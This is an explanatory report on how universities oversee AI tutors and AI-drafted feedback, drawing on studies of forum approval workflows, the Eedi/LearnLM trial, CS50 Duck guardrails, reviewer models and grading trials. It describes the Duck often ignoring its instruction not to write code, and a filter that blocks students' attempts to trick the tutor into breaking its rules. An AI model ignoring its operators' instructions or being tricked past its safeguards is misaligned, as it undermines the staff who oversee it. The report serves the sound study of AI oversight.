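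In February 2025, a student at Northeastern University in Boston found an instruction to ChatGPT in the notes on leadership models for her business course: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." The course's slides had distorted text, obvious misspellings and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. As Hill (2025) reports in *The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it*, she filed a complaint and asked for a refund of her tuition for the course, which was more than $8,000, but the university refused.

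The lecturer told Hill that he had put his existing course files through ChatGPT and two other AI tools to freshen them up. The results looked great at a glance, and he posted them online for students, though he did not use them in class. He realised they were flawed only when university officials questioned him. "In hindsight, I wish I would have looked at it more closely," he said.

The college's lecturer was an expert who had taught for nearly two decades, but he did not read the final version properly. Requiring his signature might have prompted him to do so, although he could also have signed after a glance. A second reader would have been a stronger safeguard, and would not have needed to know the subject to catch the stray instruction and the misspellings.

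Northeastern's policy now requires everyone who uses AI in their work to check its output regularly for "accuracy and appropriateness". According to The Huntington News' *Northeastern AI policies under spotlight after viral New York Times article*, the university last revised the policy on 31 March 2025, after the student found the notes. Neither the policy nor Marine Corps University's letter specifies how closely users must check.

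Students at the University of Staffordshire in England confronted their university in 2025 over AI-generated teaching material. Semafor, drawing on the Guardian, reported that the material remained in place. One student objected that the university would expel students for handing in AI-generated work. A lecturer may have checked every slide, but in a dispute like this it is unclear whether a qualified person signed off on the material. A record of who approved which version and when would let the university show students that someone did. Without such a record, the university should have an expert review the material before it continues to use it.

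## Approving each tutor reply before it is sent

A lecturer can check a worksheet a week before class, but a tutor's reply can be checked only after a student has asked a question and is waiting for the answer. Some courses already had staff approve replies drafted by other people. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes the Calculus I forum at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, where teaching assistants drafted some of the answers and the instructor verified them. With an AI tutor, the model drafts the reply and a teaching assistant or lecturer verifies it.

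The student posts a question, with any working, and the model drafts a reply that only staff can see. A reviewer accepts, edits or rejects the draft before anything reaches the student. After rejecting a draft, the reviewer can write the reply herself or tell the model what to change and ask for another. *BoilerTAI* (2024) describes a web application that gives teaching assistants these choices on the forum software Ed Discussion. The procedure repeats for every follow-up question.

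The reviewer has to look at the student's work as well as the draft. For example, the student with the car problem might post a photo of her equation and ask whether her method is right. The model drafts the reply, "Yes, find the component of the weight along the slope, then the acceleration, then the speed." The draft describes the method correctly, so a reviewer who doesn't open the photo will probably approve it and miss that she wrote cos 20° instead of sin 20°. Many students at EPFL posted photos of their notes, and the developers added software to turn the images into text for the model.

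Approval suits a discussion forum better than a live chat. Students on a forum expect to wait for a classmate or a lecturer, as Qiao, Denny and Giacaman point out in *Oversight in Action* (2025), so a pause for review bothers them less. The wait may also help, because students are tempted to ask an always-available tutor for a solution before they have thought about the problem.

### An instructor-moderated forum in Auckland

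Qiao and colleagues tried the procedure at the University of Auckland with AIDA, a tool that used GPT-4 to draft forum answers. They ran it for the first six weeks of a compulsory second-year programming course with 307 students. The instructor decided which questions to use it for.

To get a draft, the instructor typed a command as a comment under the student's post, and the software hid the comment from students. A separate search command listed the five closest earlier posts and the five closest pieces of course material, and the instructor could choose which of them the model would use. The instructor could also add instructions, for example to explain an error to someone new to the software. The draft stayed private until the instructor released it.

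The study covered 253 posts, and the instructor answered 95 of them (38 per cent) with AIDA's help. This percentage does not measure how often the instructor accepted AIDA's drafts. The instructor often deleted a first draft and asked for another with fuller instructions, and Qiao and colleagues do not report how many drafts were discarded.

More than half of the 95 adopted answers needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits were deletions. The drafts usually contained what the student needed, but also much that was unnecessary. When a student asked about one detail of an assignment, the model wrote a long answer with a code example, and the instructor cut the code. When another asked about the release of a lecture recording, the instructor pointed the model to three earlier posts and sent its short answer unchanged. The number of edits is at best a rough guide to quality, since even changing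 "cos" to "sin" reverses the verdict on a student's work.

In an interview, the instructor said that the drafts were generally good and that the tool could raise productivity, although nobody timed the work. It helped most with general questions about the programming language Java and with assignment questions whose answers were in the handouts. It was less convenient when an answer depended on very specific context, because the search returned too much to sift through. Typing a brief answer directly was sometimes quicker than using the tool.

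The instructor also used AIDA, instead of searching online, for some questions they could not answer. Approval is a much weaker check in such cases, because the instructor has no answer of their own to compare with the draft. They can at least run Java code, but to check a conceptual explanation they would have to consult a textbook, which takes away much of the time saved.

About three-quarters of the commands for a draft asked AIDA to post the reply anonymously, so that it appeared to come from another student. The instructor hoped this would encourage students to help one another. The students knew the forum included an AI module but not which posts it had written, and some replied to it as if it were a classmate. Anonymous posting seems a poor choice for a college that wants students to benefit from oversight, because a student who thinks a classmate has answered cannot know that the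 instructor checked the reply, and has less reason to rely on it. A label such as "drafted by AI, approved by the instructor" would make both the AI's role and the instructor's check clear.

### Why reviewers reject drafts that are correct

Teaching assistants at the University of California, Berkeley, made similar changes to drafts by EdBot, another forum tool based on GPT-4. In *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback*, Miroyan, Mitra and colleagues (2025) report that the assistants mostly deleted text to improve the teaching style, and that few of their edits addressed facts or relevance. The researchers also conclude that the drafts reduced the effort of answering.

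In autumn 2025, EPFL had the instructor review replies after they were posted rather than before. A small model, which the researchers had trained on 2,588 past questions and answers, posted a labelled reply almost at once, and the instructor reviewed it within 24 hours. The instructor endorsed 26.3 per cent of the replies as they stood, edited 1.4 per cent, added a comment to 27.6 per cent and deleted 44.7 per cent. Most deletions were made because the reply was too complicated or answered a different question from the one the student had in mind, not because it contained factual errors.

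If the instructor had made the same decisions before release, students would have seen none of the deleted replies but would have waited up to a day for the good ones. Nearly 70 per cent of the 105 forum users who answered a survey agreed that immediate answers saved them time, and 39 per cent trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them. Some of those students presumably acted on replies the instructor later deleted.

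The EPFL instructor rarely edited drafts because rewriting one often took more effort than adding a comment or starting again. A college should therefore make it easy to discard a draft. An approval screen that offers only "accept" and "edit" pushes the reviewer to patch an explanation she would not have chosen.

Newer models may need less correction. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, tested several on 170 real student questions and found that models such as Gemini 3 Flash could outscore the answers that busy teaching staff had originally given. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with one written by an expert. On a separate set of answers, its scores on a scale of 0 to 5 matched an expert's exactly 55 per cent of the time and were within one point about 92 per cent of the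 time. The models were not tested in a live course. Van Mullem and colleagues still recommend that a teacher review each draft, partly because students who get wrong answers from their university's own tool may abandon it for a general chatbot that gives complete solutions.

### The Eedi and LearnLM trial

A randomised trial in British secondary schools tested approval in live chat, while the pupil waited for a reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's mathematics platform at five schools in May and June 2025. LearnLM is a Google model adapted for teaching.

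Pupils worked through short sets of multiple-choice questions, and a wrong answer to the first question in a set triggered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint matched to their wrong answer and the other 74 to chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human tutor approving its messages. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and handled both kinds of chat. They had to revise each LearnLM draft until they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

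LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4 per cent) unchanged. The share rises to 76.4 per cent if it includes drafts in which tutors edited only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Among the 926 drafts that tutors changed, the most common reason was pacing (44.3 per cent). The model tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6 per cent of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 per cent adjusted its tone.

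The paper reports five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. However, after the trial the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had changed, so this review could not have found errors in drafts they had sent unchanged. Five is therefore a minimum, though the true number could still be small because the questions were simple and the model received the correct explanation with each one.

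One of the five errors was a stray phrase in Chinese. In three others, the model misstated details such as which answer the pupil had chosen. In the fifth, it gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 when restating what the pupil had said, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Because that edit changed only one character, the draft counts among the 76.4 per cent that tutors approved with little or no editing.

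The trial measured three outcomes, shown here after adjustment for pupils' earlier performance:

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered at least one later question in the set correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

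The 5.5-point difference on the next topic attracted the most attention, but it is uncertain. Its 95 per cent credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference under the study's statistical model, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Supervised LearnLM could therefore have been slightly worse than a human tutor or much better. The researchers put the probability that it was better at 93.6 per cent.

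Even that interval may be too narrow, because the analysis does not appear to account for each pupil contributing several results. The comparison used 328 supervised chats and 376 human ones, all with the same 74 pupils. The test of new learning was only one four-option question, which the pupil reached on the same day, so it cannot show whether pupils remembered the material a week later.

### What a school trial can show about universities

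The trial is good evidence that experienced teachers can approve short AI messages in a live mathematics chat without leaving pupils worse off, at least in the short term. The result might also hold for a university's basic mathematics course with similar questions. Because no pupils received LearnLM's drafts without approval, the trial cannot show whether the tutors prevented many poor conversations or the model would have done nearly as well alone.

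Eedi's platform also made the model's task easier than it would be on most university courses. Each wrong option in its questions corresponds to a known misconception, so LearnLM received an explanation of the pupil's probable mistake before it wrote anything. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told the education news site The 74 that the AI also had more detailed information about the topics pupils had covered over the previous 20 weeks than a human tutor could read during a conversation (published in Black Enterprise as *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds*, 2026). Some of LearnLM's apparent advantage could come from that information.

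A university student may bring forty lines of faulty code or half a proof, and nobody has listed the possible mistakes in advance. A university might also have replies reviewed by a graduate student who took the course two years ago, whereas 15 of Eedi's 17 tutors had taught for at least six years. The researchers caution that their results offer limited evidence for interpretive subjects such as history and literature.

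Google built the model and Eedi runs the platform, so both had an interest in a good result, but they call the trial exploratory, publish the interval and discuss several weaknesses. A university should still want an independent trial with its own students before it relies on the figures. It should include a group that receives replies sent without prior approval, with staff on hand to intervene.

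### Nights, weekends and deadlines

A model drafts a reply in seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for a person. Liu, Pankiewicz and colleagues built a virtual teaching assistant at the University of Pennsylvania to reply around the clock, partly because human assistants work limited hours. Eedi employs about 25 tutors in several time zones, available from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., according to Black Enterprise. Groot said wider access would take "an army of tutors".

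Some staff answer questions late at night. Van Mullem and colleagues reproduce a student's question from 11.38 p.m., to which a member of staff replied three minutes later. A college cannot promise such quick replies at that hour unless it pays someone to be on duty. Some delays do no harm, though. Of the 170 questions in the study's sample, 36 had no answer from staff because the students had solved the problem themselves or no longer needed help.

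Questions also arrive unevenly. The EPFL forum averaged 8.65 questions a day in autumn 2025, but the daily number ranged from 0 to 27, with peaks before homework and quiz deadlines. Weekends were among the busiest times. Barghorn and colleagues also mention nearly 700 questions in three weeks of exam preparation, or about 33 a day. A rota based on the average would have too few staff when the most students needed help.

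Suppose a teaching assistant needs five minutes to read a question, check the draft and approve or replace it. She can handle 12 questions an hour. On the evening before a deadline, 18 an hour arrive between 8 and 11 p.m. By 11 p.m., 18 students are waiting, and if she keeps working, the last of them will get a reply at 12:30 a.m. If better drafts cut her time to three minutes, she can handle 20 an hour and no backlog builds up. But if the model's drafts on that week's topic are poor and she has to write most replies herself, the queue will be longer than it was with five-minute checks.

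After the trial, Eedi informally estimated how many chats one tutor can manage by having six tutors work while others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. Tutors working alone handled an average of 2.3 chats at once, while those approving LearnLM's drafts handled 3.5. Each approved chat took longer, 5.1 minutes against 3.9, so the estimated number of chats per tutor rose from about 35 to 41 an hour. That increase would shorten a queue somewhat, but it would not let one tutor support a large lecture class.

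A college can reduce the harm from delays by telling students when staff will approve replies and by moving those hours to the evenings before deadlines. It can also give waiting students a hint that staff have already checked. On Eedi's platform, a pupil who cancelled a chat before the tutor's first message received a pre-written hint instead. For the car problem, the hint might tell the student to draw the forces and mark the angle. She could work on that at midnight without the risk of the model confirming her mistaken use of cosine.

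### Approval without reading

A long queue also pressures the reviewer to read less carefully. Accepting a draft takes one click, but rejecting it usually means writing a reply while other students wait. The EPFL instructors who assessed the model before its release noted that its errors were typically subtle, so a quick look would miss many of them.

In Eedi's figures, a typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If each turn involved one draft, a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would approve a message roughly every 11 seconds. That may be enough time for a one-line question about common factors, but it is not enough to follow a student's derivation, find the wrong trigonometric function and notice that the draft has overlooked it.

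AI drafts do not always make reviewers passive. Teaching assistants interviewed for *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a study of AI-drafted feedback, used the drafts to start writing and to check their own reading of students' answers. But a log that records only who clicked "accept" cannot show whether a reviewer worked this way or approved everything.

Showing the reviewer the student's question and working before the draft could help. The software could require a few words on what is wrong before it reveals the draft. For the car problem, "cosine should be sine" would be enough. A draft that praised the equation would then contradict the reviewer's own note. This would add perhaps half a minute to each reply, so a college might require it only when a student asks whether her work is correct. A glance at the draft is enough for a question about when a lecture recording will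 appear.

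## Supervising tutors that answer students directly

Few colleges have staff on duty at midnight to approve an AI tutor's draft replies. When the tutor answers students directly, staff can still choose its instructions and documents, test it, have software check each reply, limit how much students use it, and read the records afterwards.

The main example is the CS50 Duck, the AI tutor for CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course. About 70 summer students were the first to try it, in 2023. By mid-November 2024, about 211,000 students, most of them online, had used it, and it had processed 10 million queries.

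### Instructions, course documents and tests

The Duck's instructions tell the model to act as a teaching assistant and guide students towards solutions. For questions on the course forum, the software also gave the model 30-second segments of lecture captions, as Liu, Zenke and colleagues explain in *Teaching CS50 with AI* (2024). A senior member of staff from outside the development team checked the 64 forum answers from summer 2023 and found that 22 of the 25 on course content were correct, compared with only 30 of the 39 on administrative matters. The syllabus had changed since the model's training, and lecture captions are a poor source for this year's deadlines. A college should therefore give its tutor the current course handbook as well as the teaching material.

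Instructions were a weak control. The model had been told not to write solutions in code, so Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving AI in CS50* (2025), searched the 10 million replies for code blocks. They found them in 22 per cent of replies and 48 per cent of conversations. These figures are a rough sign of how often the model ignored the instruction. They are not an error rate, since the code may have been correct and some blocks may have shown only a harmless example. The team blames "instruction dilution", in which a model follows long, detailed rules less reliably. A lecturer who adds a rule after every bad reply may therefore make the model less likely to follow the existing ones.

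A tutor's replies can also change when the supplier updates the model. Code blocks appeared in 20 per cent of replies when the Duck ran on GPT-4 and in 25 per cent after it moved to GPT-4o. A college should repeat its tests whenever the underlying model changes, even if it has not changed its own instructions.

Limiting a tutor to a narrow subject may reduce hallucinations. In Northeastern University's *A Chatbot Named Ada, and Two Years of Staying Power*, an instructor says her chatbot hallucinates little because it is restricted to calculus, though this is her impression, not a measurement.

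To test new instructions, the CS50 team took 50 questions that students had asked over the previous year and generated two replies to each, one under the current instructions and one under a draft that told the model to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing errors. Twenty-nine teaching assistants chose the better reply. On debugging questions, they preferred the current instructions by 53 per cent to 46. Assistants with at least two semesters' experience preferred the draft by 52 per cent to 46. Staff evidently disagreed about how much help a tutor should give, and a course leader has to settle that before anyone can write good instructions.

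The team then tried two other remedies, adding four example conversations to the instructions and training a model further on 50 examples. In 480 comparisons of whole conversations, teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale preferred these versions to the original about 60 per cent of the time. All the versions ran on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the one students used, so the gain might differ in the real tutor.

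Comparisons like these show which reply staff prefer, but both replies may be wrong, so a college also needs test questions with known answers. For the car problem, the testers could submit an equation with cos 20° and ask whether it is right, submit the correct equation and insist that it is wrong, and demand the full solution. They should ask each question several times in different words, because the model may pass once and fail the next time.

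### Automatic checks on each reply

In the Harvard Gazette's *Taming the Duck, for starters* (2026), David Malan, who built CS50, says that written instructions alone tend not to be enough, so his team has written code that evaluates a reply before the student sees it and sometimes rejects it or tries again. Malan says the problem of unwanted code is "much better now" but gives no figure to compare with the earlier 22 per cent.

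A simple check of this kind could look for the symbols that open a block of code, discard any draft that contains them and have the model write another. For the car problem, a similar program could look for "11.6" and stop the tutor from giving away the final speed. It could not stop a reply that wrongly tells the student cos 20° is correct, because the error can't be detected from the wording alone. Judging the physics takes a person, a purpose-built physics program like Andes or a second language model.

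*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that combines these methods. A fixed program looks for solutions written in code, a second model judges replies during the conversation, and another model audits the records every night. The program misses solutions written in prose or in another programming language, and the second model is meant to catch those. The system passed its tests on about two dozen scripted student turns, which is too few to show how it would perform with a real class.

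*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the second-model approach in more detail. In its system, first called the Dean of LLM Tutors, one model drafts feedback on a submitted assignment. A reviewer model then reads the assignment, the student's work and the draft, and scores the draft on 16 points. Six concern content, such as clarity and whether the comments are specific, and seven concern the kind of help given, such as advice on next steps. The other three cover whether the draft misreads the assignment or the student's work, contradicts itself or conflicts with known facts. Depending on the scores, the system is meant to release the draft, choose a better one from several candidates or have the tutor model write another.

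For the test, eight models wrote feedback on 200 artificial computer science submissions modelled on real coursework. Three researchers scored the feedback. The team then trained GPT-4.1 further on 100 of the scored examples and compared its judgements on held-out examples with the researchers' scores. The figures for human coders come from a separate set of 16 pieces of feedback that all three researchers scored independently, so the comparison between GPT-4.1 and human coders is rough.

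| | Trained reviewer model | Human coders (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 16 points | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy on hallucinations | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement on hallucinations beyond chance (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The first row makes the model look as good as a person, but the last is more informative for a college that worries about false explanations. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Accuracy can be high even if a reviewer is useless. If 10 drafts in 100 contain a hallucination, a reviewer that passes every draft is 90 per cent accurate but catches no hallucinations.

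Another model, o3-pro, did somewhat better on hallucinations, with a kappa of 0.43 when its instructions included examples. But the researchers could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro when they scored hallucinations, which may have inflated both models' scores. Training GPT-4.1 on the researchers' written explanations as well as their scores reduced its accuracy on hallucinations to 50.7 per cent. A college that adjusts an automatic reviewer should test it again before relying on it.

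The study tested the scoring but not the full cycle of rejection and redrafting, and no student received the feedback. Qian and colleagues advise colleges to treat automated review as "a safeguard rather than as a guarantee of feedback quality". They recommend that people set the thresholds, audit the results periodically and decide in advance what happens to feedback that fails. Live tutoring would require even more caution, because the study tested single comments on finished work, not replies that depend on earlier turns.

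Software can also check what students send. The 2024 version of the Duck scanned each request for unusual patterns of symbols. If it found any, it used GPT-4 to check whether the student was trying to trick the tutor into breaking its rules, and it ended the session if the answer was yes. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (2024), a school-level study, describes a safety filter that checks every message from both the pupil and the tutor and can redirect or end the conversation. Before launch, educators tried to provoke failures in 57 conversations and identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged. The developers used this feedback to set the filter's thresholds. Such a filter protects pupils from harmful messages but would not catch the mistake about the cosine.

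### Limits on questions

Malan told the Harvard Gazette that some students had asked the Duck about 200 questions, more than any human teacher would answer before sending a student back to work. The team borrowed a limit from video games. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, a student starts with ten hearts, uses one for each question and regains one every three minutes. A student could ask at most about 30 questions in the first hour and 20 an hour after that, so 200 questions would take nine and a half hours. Malan says the team is still adjusting the limit.

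The hearts save money, because Harvard pays for each request, and they give students a reason to think before they ask. Too much help is also a concern. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a study in which an AI assistant hurt college students' grades. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a system at Ashoka University in India that limits daily use, requires a well-formulated question, and asks students to reflect on the exchange. It reports that students moved from vague requests to breaking problems into parts within two to three weeks, though the course had presumably taught them some of this by then.

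A usage limit does not make individual replies more accurate, and it may send students to other chatbots. CS50 treats the use of ChatGPT and similar tools as academic dishonesty unless a course explicitly allows it. Without such a rule, and students willing to follow it, a student who reaches the limit can switch to a chatbot whose records the college will never see.

### What instructors can see and change in LLteacher

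*LLteacher* (Furfaro and Mosciatti, 2025), an open-source tool for statistics homework, gives the instructor unusually direct access to the settings and records. The instructor writes a problem and its solution, which the model may use to guide the student but must not reveal. The solution can also contain teaching directions, such as the order in which to introduce ideas. On a settings page, the instructor can switch to another model or rewrite the instructions that apply to all assignments. Another page lists which students have submitted their work and which are still working. The instructor grades the homework by reading each student's complete conversation.

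The instructor controls only the instructions and material that the model works from, although Furfaro and Mosciatti write that the instructor has control over the answers. An error in the instructor's solution is particularly dangerous because the tutor may steer the whole class towards it. If the solution to the car problem mistakenly used cos 20°, LLteacher could mark every correct equation as wrong. A colleague should check these solutions as carefully as an exam's answer key.

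The conversations in Furfaro and Mosciatti's paper are simulated, and no class had yet used the tool when they wrote the paper. Their arrangement has one clear advantage over a general archive of chats because the instructor has to open the records to grade.

As use of an AI tutor grows, staff soon cannot read every exchange. In one cybersecurity course, 309 students sent an AI tutor 142,526 queries in a semester, according to *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026). At half a minute for each query and its reply, one staff member would need nearly 1,200 hours to read them all.

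### How many replies to audit

A lecturer can estimate how common errors are from a random sample, without reading the whole record. Suppose a share *p* of all replies is wrong and she draws *n* replies at random. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She sets this chance to 5 per cent to find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a sample that has no errors. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. That gives *np* ≈ 3, so if she finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

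If the lecturer reads 300 replies and finds no error, the limit is therefore 1 per cent. A tutor with a true error rate of 1 per cent would produce 300 correct replies in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. She can say that the rate is probably below 1 per cent, but not that the tutor makes no mistakes. The last column below applies the limit to the cybersecurity course, assuming one reply to each query.

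| Replies read, all correct | Upper limit on error rate | Wrong replies this would still allow in a semester |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | about 14,250 |
| 100 | 3% | about 4,280 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,430 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 430 |

The rule works only for a sample without errors. One error in 300 replies raises the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent. Smaller samples leave much more doubt. The Duck gave three wrong answers out of 25 on course content, which, if the 25 were a random sample, would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28 per cent.

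The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the replies they read, but they miss some. If they detect 60 per cent of errors, finding none in 300 replies puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7 per cent, and the lecturer would have to read 500 to bring it back to 1 per cent.

She learns more from 300 replies drawn from 300 conversations than from 300 drawn from ten, because replies in one conversation tend to share the same mistake. She still has to read the earlier turns to judge each reply. A low overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for one kind of question. In the cybersecurity course, 11.3 per cent of queries asked the tutor to confirm something, as the student with the cosine did. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 34 of these, and even if all 34 replies were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that kind of question would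 be about 9 per cent.

A lecturer worried that the tutor wrongly confirms students' answers should sample its confirmations separately. If the supplier replaces the model, the lecturer has to start the count again, because the old sample provides little evidence about the new model's replies.

### Dashboards and the case of Learnvia

A dashboard summarises the records so that staff do not have to open them one by one, but its usefulness for oversight depends on what it shows. The school-level WhatsApp tutor, which had 8,168 pupils in its field deployment, gave staff dashboards of the most recent and the riskiest conversations. These lists help staff look for harm, but staff cannot calculate an overall error rate from them because the conversations are not a random sample. Many other dashboards show students' progress, so a lecturer may see that half the class failed a question on slopes without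 learning that the tutor had wrongly told some of them to use the cosine.

Learnvia, a nonprofit that Carnegie Mellon University launched to improve introductory college mathematics, provides free Calculus I courseware with lessons, homework, quizzes, discussion forums and an AI tutor. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Expands Learnvia to Military Colleges* announces that Valley Forge Military College in Pennsylvania will be the first military college to join, with others expected over the following year. The network already includes 41 colleges and universities.

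Learnvia tells faculty that they keep control of the course's structure and pacing. It lists due dates, discussions and the class roster among the things instructors manage, and says grading runs "with AI feedback". Learnvia's *Announcement* also promises instructors real-time insight into students' progress. These features help a lecturer run the course and notice who is struggling, but none of them involves checking what the tutor told a cadet.

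It is not publicly known who reviews the tutor's replies. Neither Carnegie Mellon's announcement nor a press release from Unicon (2026), which helped with the software engineering, names a person or office that reads them, before or after students receive them. The announcement says that faculty, researchers and institutions will continually improve the courseware, which could include reading samples of conversations, but it does not say that anyone does so. McGraw Hill's *Learning Coach FAQs*, which cover a comparable commercial product, say that human subject-matter experts review and edit its AI-generated videos. The publisher makes no similar claim about the AI tutor's replies in live conversations with students.

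Valley Forge should therefore ask Learnvia who samples the replies, how many they read, what error rate they have found and whether its own lecturers can open cadets' conversations. Calculus is the same at a military college as anywhere else, so a mathematician at any member college could read the replies. A shared programme could be better for this than 41 separate ones, because an error that one college finds could be corrected for all of them. But nobody will read the replies if each college assumes that Carnegie Mellon does and Carnegie Mellon leaves it to the colleges.

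### Student reports and corrections

Students see far more of the tutor's replies than any auditor does. A button beside each reply that sends the whole conversation to a named member of staff is easy to add, but students will not report false explanations they do not notice. Trust in the tutor probably adds to the problem. In a mid-semester survey of CS50 students in autumn 2023, 69 per cent said they were very or generally confident that the AI tools' answers were accurate.

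Students may also stay silent about a mistake because it has no consequences for them. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an AI system that interviewed and graded 11 students in a course on AI literacy. None asked for a regrade, probably because nothing depended on the grades. The researchers still audited the conversations after the semester with both human and model judges, since they did not take the lack of requests as proof that the grading was sound.

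Staff at Harvard could endorse, amend or delete the Duck's answers on the course forum after it posted them. In autumn 2023 they endorsed 70 of 180 answers. Liu and colleagues doubt that the low share reflects the Duck's accuracy and suggest that students may have brought it harder questions after failing to get help elsewhere. The figure is also hard to interpret because an unendorsed answer could be wrong or just unread, so the records should distinguish between the two.

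Mistakes are harder to correct in a private chat than on a forum, where everyone can see the amended answer. If the lecturer finds the exchange in which the tutor approved cos 20°, she should first send that student the right equation and a short explanation, then search the records for other students who received similar advice. If the mistake came from a faulty document, she can replace the document. If it came from the model, another instruction may not help, so she should add the case to the test questions and see whether the tutor still fails. Until it passes, she can have the software stop confirming equations and send those questions to a teaching assistant to answer in the morning.

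## Checking AI-drafted feedback and grades in universities

A marker grading essays or problem sheets has time to check what a model has drafted. The model compares the work with the marking criteria, proposes a judgement on each criterion and drafts comments. The marker keeps, changes or discards each proposal, and the student sees only what the marker releases.

### One script, criterion by criterion

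Suppose the car problem carries one mark each for a diagram of the forces, the component of the weight along the slope, Newton's second law, the equation for the final speed, and the answer with its unit. A student makes the usual cosine slip and then works correctly to 19.2 metres per second. The model marks the second and fifth criteria as failed and proposes three marks. The marker agrees about the second but reverses the fifth, because the answer follows from the earlier slip and her course does not penalise the same mistake twice. She awards four marks.

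She also has to read the comments. If the student can resubmit, "Use sin 20° here" gives too much away, and she could instead ask which side of the triangle lies along the slope.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called FeedbackWriter that follows this procedure for economics essays at the University of Michigan. For each criterion, the model picks out the relevant sentences, judges whether they meet the criterion and drafts a comment. The marker sees the sentences highlighted in the essay and can reverse the judgement with a click, which also switches the suggested comment between praise and criticism. The AI comment appears beside one that instructors wrote for earlier classes. The box for the final comment starts empty, so an inattentive marker does not send the AI comment by default.

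The tool needed more explicit criteria than the human markers. One criterion was "a thorough welfare analysis". Teaching assistants knew from the course what that included, but a model might accept an essay that covered only part of it. The new version required students to explain why deadweight loss (the value lost when a market trades too much or too little) exists and why it was large in this case.

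In the software described in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, a teaching assistant marks the answer, clicks "Done Grading", and only then sees a draft comment. The course's instructors asked for this order because they worried that assistants would rely on the AI too much. FeedbackWriter, by contrast, shows the model's judgements from the start. The Michigan assistants said they formed their own view first, but the software did not require it. For work that counts towards a grade, a college should prefer software that hides the draft until the marker has entered a mark.

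### The two trials

Researchers tested both tools in randomised trials in real courses. The Michigan trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, each responsible for one section of the class. Students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments. For the first essay, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants and their sections to FeedbackWriter, which ran on GPT-4o, and the others to the same screen without AI. The groups swapped for the second essay. Assistants without AI had the same criteria and collection of earlier comments.

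The markers were unusually well prepared. All had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, and they met weekly to agree on standards. A university that gives the tool to untrained markers with only a week until the deadline should not expect the same results.

The trial in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* took place in an advanced machine learning course in autumn 2025, with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. The teaching assistants had to mark every answer but could choose whether to comment. For each of four homework assignments, the researchers randomly split the students into two groups. The teaching assistants saw AI drafts for one group's answers to the first question, the other group's answers to the second, and so on. One teaching assistant marked all the answers to a given question, so the trial compared the same person's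 work with and without drafts. It covered 2,828 answers.

### What the Michigan markers kept and reversed

The Michigan assistants wrote 6,121 comments on 703 essays with FeedbackWriter. They adopted 3,141 AI suggestions, equal to 51.3 per cent of the comments, and 1,348 of the instructors' earlier comments. They edited 806 comments after inserting them, often to add a hint, point to a passage or cut an explanation that busy students would skip.

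The model drafted a comment for each of about 35 criteria per essay, nearly 25,000 in all. The assistants used roughly one in eight of these, so the 51.3 per cent is not an acceptance rate. Many of the unused comments would have been praise for criteria that the essay already met, so leaving them out does not mean the assistants thought them wrong.

Reversed judgements are better evidence of disagreement. The markers reversed an average of 2.83 of the model's judgements per essay. Lu and colleagues also report 2,747 corrections in total, or 11.3 per cent of the judgements, but that would be nearly four per essay, which does not match the average. By either figure, the markers overruled the model often enough to affect students.

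The assistants overruled the model more than four times per essay on the first assignment, but less than once per essay on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria. The assistants had swapped groups, so the drop cannot be due to the same people getting used to the tool and checking less. But the second group may have been less inclined to overrule the model, or the second essay may have been easier to judge.

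The researchers also had an expert mark 60 essays from the course, which took more than 13 hours. The expert disagreed with the model on 15.4 per cent of 2,100 judgements, a somewhat higher share than the assistants reversed. The assistants may therefore have left some mistakes uncorrected, although the expert read different essays and human markers also disagree with one another.

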